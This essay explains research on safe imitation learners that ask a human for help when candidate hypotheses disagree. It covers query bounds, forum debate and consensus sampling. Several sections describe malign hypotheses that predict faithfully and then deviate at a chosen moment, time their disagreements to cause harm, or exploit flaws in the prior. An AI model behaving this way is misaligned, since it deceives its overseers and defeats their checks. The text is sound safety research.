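The imitator ignores D because D's ratio is below 0.02. It sends the email with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. With a smaller α, the imitator would also consider D, and the lowest probability of sending would be zero, so it would never send an email without asking.

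Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation has four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the demonstrator chooses each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four features, there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations give strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. Over 32,768 steps, which included about 12,000 requests for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

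### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees require the demonstrator's true policy to be in the class. If its prior weight is w, the probability that it always stays among the policies the imitator consults is at least

1 − α/w

The true policy drops out only if its weight falls below α. When the data come from the true policy, the chance that this ever happens is at most α/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. In the travel agency example, α was 10^(−14), so with equal prior weights this chance is at most about five in a billion.

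While the true policy is on the list, the imitator can't choose an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An action that the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero. But the questions can still make some actions more likely than they should be. In the email example, if B is the true policy, the total probability of sending is

0.7 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.84

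This is 1.2 times the demonstrator's probability of 0.7. In general, an imitator that asks with probability θ can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1 + θ. These factors multiply, so a hundred steps with θ = 0.2 could make a particular sequence of actions up to 1.2^100 (about 80 million) times more likely.

The imitator therefore also has to ask less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the query probabilities θ₁, θ₂, … satisfy

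E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum of the cubes is finite, the query probability must shrink towards zero, although the total number of questions may be infinite. A query probability of 1/√t at step t would fit this pattern. It leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stops completely.

The main theorem says that if an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts. For an event with probability p under the demonstrator, the bound under the imitator is roughly

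t² · s / (ln(1/p))³

after t steps, where s is the right-hand side of the query bound. The theorem covers the cases in which the true policy stays on the list, and it assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chooses it. It doesn't require a limit on how bad the event can be, whereas earlier theory measured harm by a bounded loss.

For the travel agency, s is about 2 × 10^50, although the imitator needed only about 487 questions. In that example, the bound on unlikely events doesn't fall below 1 until p is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19), so it is almost useless for an event the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs. It does rule out events the demonstrator would never cause. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could improve the dependence on α. Since α has to be smaller than w, the query bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴.

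### Fewer questions with deterministic hypotheses

Cohen announced the result in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a learned system doesn't pursue goals its designers never intended. One commenter replied that the number of questions could be unacceptably high even if the demonstrator is deterministic.

The commenter's example has one true hypothesis and N − 1 malign ones, all with equal weight, and N important decisions. Take N = 1,000. On one decision, all 999 malign hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, 998 of them are right and one disagrees. Every decision therefore has one hypothesis against all the rest, with no indication of whether the exception is the true one, so the predictor has to ask about all 1,000. A majority vote would make only one mistake, the catastrophic prediction.

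Cohen pointed out that earlier answers would already have eliminated some hypotheses by the time of the later decisions, but accepted the conclusion. The number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. The commenter thought the weight w of an accurate model of a person might be below 2^(−10^14), which would make the guarantee useless in the worst case.

Another commenter replied with a sketch of a better method for deterministic hypotheses. It assumes two known limits: the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and all malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. The predictor discards everything with a weight below δ at the start. Before each symbol, it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, called p₀, and of those that predict 1, called p₁. It then follows three rules:

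- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, it outputs 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, it outputs 1.
- Otherwise, it asks the person and eliminates the hypotheses that were wrong.

Malign hypotheses can change the difference between p₀ and p₁ by at most ε. If p₀ and p₁ differ by more than ε, the prediction would therefore be the same without them. The output is then safe if every predictor without malign hypotheses is safe. The commenter considered that assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification.

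While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a question arises only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, at most 2ε remains. Each further question eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, so at most about 2ε/δ more questions can arise.

| Least weight of the true hypothesis (δ) | Greatest total weight of malign hypotheses (ε) | Most questions, approximately |
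|---|---|---|
| 2^(−30) | 2^(−30) | 32 |
| 2^(−30) | 2^(−20) | 2,070 |
| 2^(−130) | 2^(−30) | 2.5 × 10^30 |

The important quantity is the ratio ε/δ, which measures how much more weight the malign hypotheses could have than the true one. A complicated true hypothesis is not a problem in itself, since about 10,000 questions would be enough if δ and ε were both 2^(−10,000). In the example with 1,000 decisions, the ratio is 999, so the sketch doesn't avoid the hard case, but it shows that the hard case requires malign hypotheses to outweigh the true one by a large factor.

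The first commenter agreed that the sketch settles the number of questions for a Bayesian predictor and a deterministic person, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more.

### Telling probabilities apart

The sketch depends on eliminating hypotheses permanently. When two deterministic hypotheses disagree, one answer from the demonstrator rules out at least one of them. But two stochastic policies can disagree slightly at every step without any single answer ruling out either one.

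Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions with probability 0.50 each, and a rival policy gives the first action a probability of 0.51. On average, each answer favors the true policy by

½ · ln(0.50/0.51) + ½ · ln(0.50/0.49) ≈ 0.0002

in natural logarithms. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require a total of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so reaching them takes about 35,000 answers.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator must also wait for those answers. If it uses just these two policies, their lowest probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49, so it asks only 1% of the time. The table shows how these numbers change with the rival policy.

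| Rival's probability for the first action | Chance of asking at each step | Answers needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25% | 48 | 190 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 340 | 3,400 |
| 0.51 | 1% | 35,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.501 | 0.1% | 3.5 million | 3.5 billion |

For a small disagreement of size θ, the imitator asks with probability θ, and each answer provides information roughly proportional to θ². The expected information per step is therefore roughly proportional to θ³. The query bound contains cubes because the imitator needs only a limited amount of this information to find the true policy.

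The rival also has a small influence while it remains. The imitator chooses the first action with probability 0.505 instead of 0.50 (0.50 on its own plus 0.005 after asking). A malign policy could use this to make an outcome slightly more likely for millions of steps, whereas with deterministic hypotheses it could only make the imitator ask a question.

The sketch's author expected the method to extend to stochastic people. The first commenter guessed that the number of questions would then grow like (ε/δ)², since malign hypotheses could make small changes to the probabilities. If ε/δ is 1,024, this means about a million questions instead of a few thousand. A reason for caution, given in another reply, is that if a hypothesis deviates with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the probabilities go to zero but their sum grows without limit. This can't happen with deterministic predictions,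 because each is either right or wrong, so deviations that die out must be finite in number.

This doesn't mean that a predictor of this kind should use deterministic hypotheses. If the demonstrator sometimes chooses at random, as the travel agent does, input tapes cause the same problem as for the information-seeking agent at the noisy arm. When each tape is a separate hypothesis, the tapes disagree before every random choice, so the predictor never stops querying. After enough random choices, the tape that matches the demonstrator also has a prior weight below any fixed δ. A single stochastic policy with the right probabilities avoids these queries, because the imitator only needs the probability of each action.

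If one program reproduces everything the person does, deterministic hypotheses require far fewer questions than stochastic ones. Stochastic hypotheses are necessary when the person's behavior contains noise that no program can predict.

### Malign hypotheses that deviate once

If a deterministic malign hypothesis matches the true one until it deviates, a learner that consults both asks a single question when they disagree, and the answer eliminates the malign one. The remaining danger is that there could be too many malign hypotheses, each causing a question at a different time.

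Cohen thought the worst case would be rare. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the wrong hypotheses with more weight than the true one should predict a different paragraph, so that observation would eliminate them. As long as each observation eliminates at least half of those that remain, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Eventually, only competent hypotheses would remain. Cohen expected many of these to deviate at the same important moments, so one question could eliminate a whole group.

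Spreading the deviations out would require more questions and might exhaust the person answering them. Cohen compared this to a public good, because a malign hypothesis that causes a question loses its chance, while the remaining malign hypotheses benefit. The first commenter answered that competent agents would not all choose a moment when the predictor was almost certain to ask. Another participant noted that the class also contains malign hypotheses that cooperate whether or not it serves their goals.

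The participants also disagreed about the effect of a limit on how many questions the person will answer. The first commenter argued that if there are a billion competent malign hypotheses and the person will answer only a billion questions, the predictor must leave some important moments unprotected. Cohen replied that the predictor decides whether to ask only after it has seen what each hypothesis predicts, so a deviation always causes a question while the true hypothesis is on the list. Cohen also preferred to limit the share of steps with questions rather than the total number of questions. A malign hypothesis would then do best to wait in case the true one drops off the list, or in case the operators tire of the questions and raise α.

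Their disagreement again depends on the relative weight of malign hypotheses. If one malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there are about 2^100 ways to pad it with useless bits without making it longer than the true one. Cohen guessed that the true hypothesis would be shorter, since a malign one must contain an accurate predictor. The first commenter gave a counterexample to the assumption that part of a program must be simpler than the whole. A short program can generate and run a longer program that would take more bits to write out directly. For a trillion-bit model of a person, a 100-bit advantage would be only one part in ten billion.

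### Reducing the weight of malign hypotheses

The number of questions depends on ε/δ, so one could try to lower this ratio by changing the prior. By 2017, Taylor had examined several ways to do this in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Taylor's example is a predictor that must forecast what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year.

One approach is to give the predictor the anthropic update that Christiano's simulators can make and M can't. Taylor calls such a predictor "naturalized", because it accounts for being a physical object in the world it predicts. But aliens could then build many copies of the predictor, give them the same past data, and continue the data with a manipulative message. A predictor that reasons correctly about which copy it might be would give this message a high probability. Excluding simulations wouldn't solve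 the problem, because the aliens could use real planets resembling Earth, which Taylor calls "zoos".

Another approach is to give more weight to copies of the predictor whose decisions affect a large part of the universe. An ordinary Earth might have far more influence than a zoo. Designers would then need to know which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything about the universe. If their measure of importance were wrong, the aliens could give the zoos control of a region that the measure overvalued. Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about this approach.

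A speed prior might favor a direct model of the person in the room over one that includes a whole alien civilization. Taylor doubted that this would be enough, because a hypothesis could use short, fast abstract reasoning about aliens without simulating them. A commenter objected that the hypothesis would still need to work out what the aliens would send. Demski argued that a malign hypothesis could also spread a long computation over the whole time the system is running, so that it never exceeds a time limit on each step.

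Taylor also mentions Christiano's suggestion that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Each step of computation in such a network has its own parameters, which must be set to the right values, so a long internal simulation would need very many of them. A network that reuses its parameters can repeat a computation without needing more, and a large enough one could run the Game of Life. Taylor leaves open whether the argument could extend to networks with weight sharing.

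A commenter under Taylor's post divided the problem into two parts. The designers first have to make the weight of the correct hypothesis comparable to that of the malign ones, and the predictor then has to act safely while both remain plausible. For the first part, the commenter suggested letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code using almost no bits. "The place where this code is running" would then be a short description of the camera's location. Asking for help is meant to solve the second part.

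The deterministic sketch's author proposed another change to the prior. It keeps the usual preference for simple laws of physics but selects a random finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, to process the output of the physics program. This automaton serves as the bridge rule, which turns events in the world into observations. A bridge rule can then be long without losing much prior probability if it is easy to compute, so a simulation hypothesis would gain little from having a shorter one.

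The first commenter, who had tried something similar, worried about giant worlds that run every possible program, where the bridge rule could pick out the desired program without a penalty in the prior. The sketch's author answered that there would be a penalty, because picking out an n-bit program needs a particular automaton with about n states. The chance that a random automaton with m states contains it is roughly m^(−n), far below the 2^(−n) that the program would have in an ordinary prior. The first commenter still feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. The sketch's author was more optimistic, because most flaws should affect the weights of the true and malign hypotheses similarly.

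### The true hypothesis and the cost of asking

Even with a small ε/δ, the guarantees require the class to contain the true hypothesis. Cohen thinks this condition is more realistic for imitating a person than for predicting the whole world, because the imitator can be larger than the person. Demski disagrees, arguing that even a brain with only 100 neurons and ten configurations for each would have 10^100 possible states, so a class guaranteed to contain an exact copy would be impossibly large. If the class contains only approximations, a malign hypothesis might occasionally predict better than the best honest one and push it off the list. The remaining malign hypotheses could then agree on a false prediction without triggering a question.

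Cohen and colleagues concede that the condition is often infeasible. They think the imitator would plausibly remain safe if the best approximation in the class also makes the bad events unlikely, but they do not prove it. They also have no general method for estimating w, which designers need to choose α. A long initial period in which the demonstrator makes every choice could increase the true policy's weight, unless competing policies behave almost identically to it throughout that period.

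Demski considers the timing of the questions a more serious problem. A malign hypothesis can't control the answer, but it can time its disagreement so that a self-driving car asks for help during an emergency maneuver, or so that the person is likely to answer badly. Asking also affects the world, and a malign hypothesis might trigger a question when this effect is harmful. The deterministic sketch rules this out only by assuming that a question can never make safe behavior unsafe. The first commenter on Cohen's post also worried that many well-designed systems could stop and wait for help at the same time.

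Training the predictor in a safe place until the questions stop would not solve this, because two programs can agree for an enormous time before they differ. Demski notes that for programs of at most ℓ bits, the best bound on when the last disagreement occurs grows like the busy beaver function, faster than any computable function. The deterministic sketch limits the number of questions, but one could still come after any practical training period.

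### Trained predictors

Researchers would like similar guarantees for systems that learn from data without searching a universal class. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests that language models, which learn to predict text, might be relatively easy to make safe because prediction is a simple objective. But people can't infer how a model will behave on data unlike its training data just from knowing that it was trained on a prediction task. Like a malign hypothesis, it could predict well throughout training and then behave differently.

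Training usually produces one network, which leaves no other hypotheses to compare it with. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant compared training to selecting the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Consulting many hypotheses would multiply the computation needed for every prediction, perhaps by a factor of ε/δ. Another approach might look for alternatives only when they matter. One suggestion is to train a second model to make the opposite prediction and compare how quickly the two models learn, or how large their parameters become.

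Demski considers a simpler version, which trains 100 networks with different starting values and settings and accepts a prediction only if they all agree. If each run independently had a 10% chance of producing a safe network, ten runs would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one, and 44 runs would have a 99% chance. But the runs are probably far from independent. If the training method tends to produce unsafe networks, all 100 may have the same flaw.

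Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that a method for combining k models can produce an answer whose risk is comparable to the average risk of the safest s of them, without knowing which ones those are. If the models don't agree enough, the method gives no answer. The guarantee doesn't require any model to match the true source of the data, so it avoids the assumption that limits Cohen and colleagues' theorem. But it offers no protection if fewer than s of the models are safe.

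The method compares the probabilities that the models give to possible answers. In a talk about the work, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) explained the case of two models. For any set of unsafe answers, the probability that the method gives one of them is at most some multiple of the probability under the safer model. If that model gives such answers a probability of one in a billion and the multiple is ten, the method's risk is at most one in 100 million. No one has to recognize an unsafe answer by reading it, which matters because some harmful outputs provably cannot be detected that way.

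This approach needs stochastic models. If two good models were deterministic programs, each with one fixed answer, they would disagree about nearly every request, even when both answers were harmless. Asked to write a letter, for example, they would almost never produce exactly the same one. Two stochastic models can both give some probability to the same letter, and the method relies on this overlap. Kalai noted that the method may have to abstain when the models have no answers in common.

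Cui, Fu and colleagues found in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling avoids unsafe answers by abstaining often, which makes it less useful. They also found that it is highly vulnerable when someone deliberately manipulates the unsafe models.
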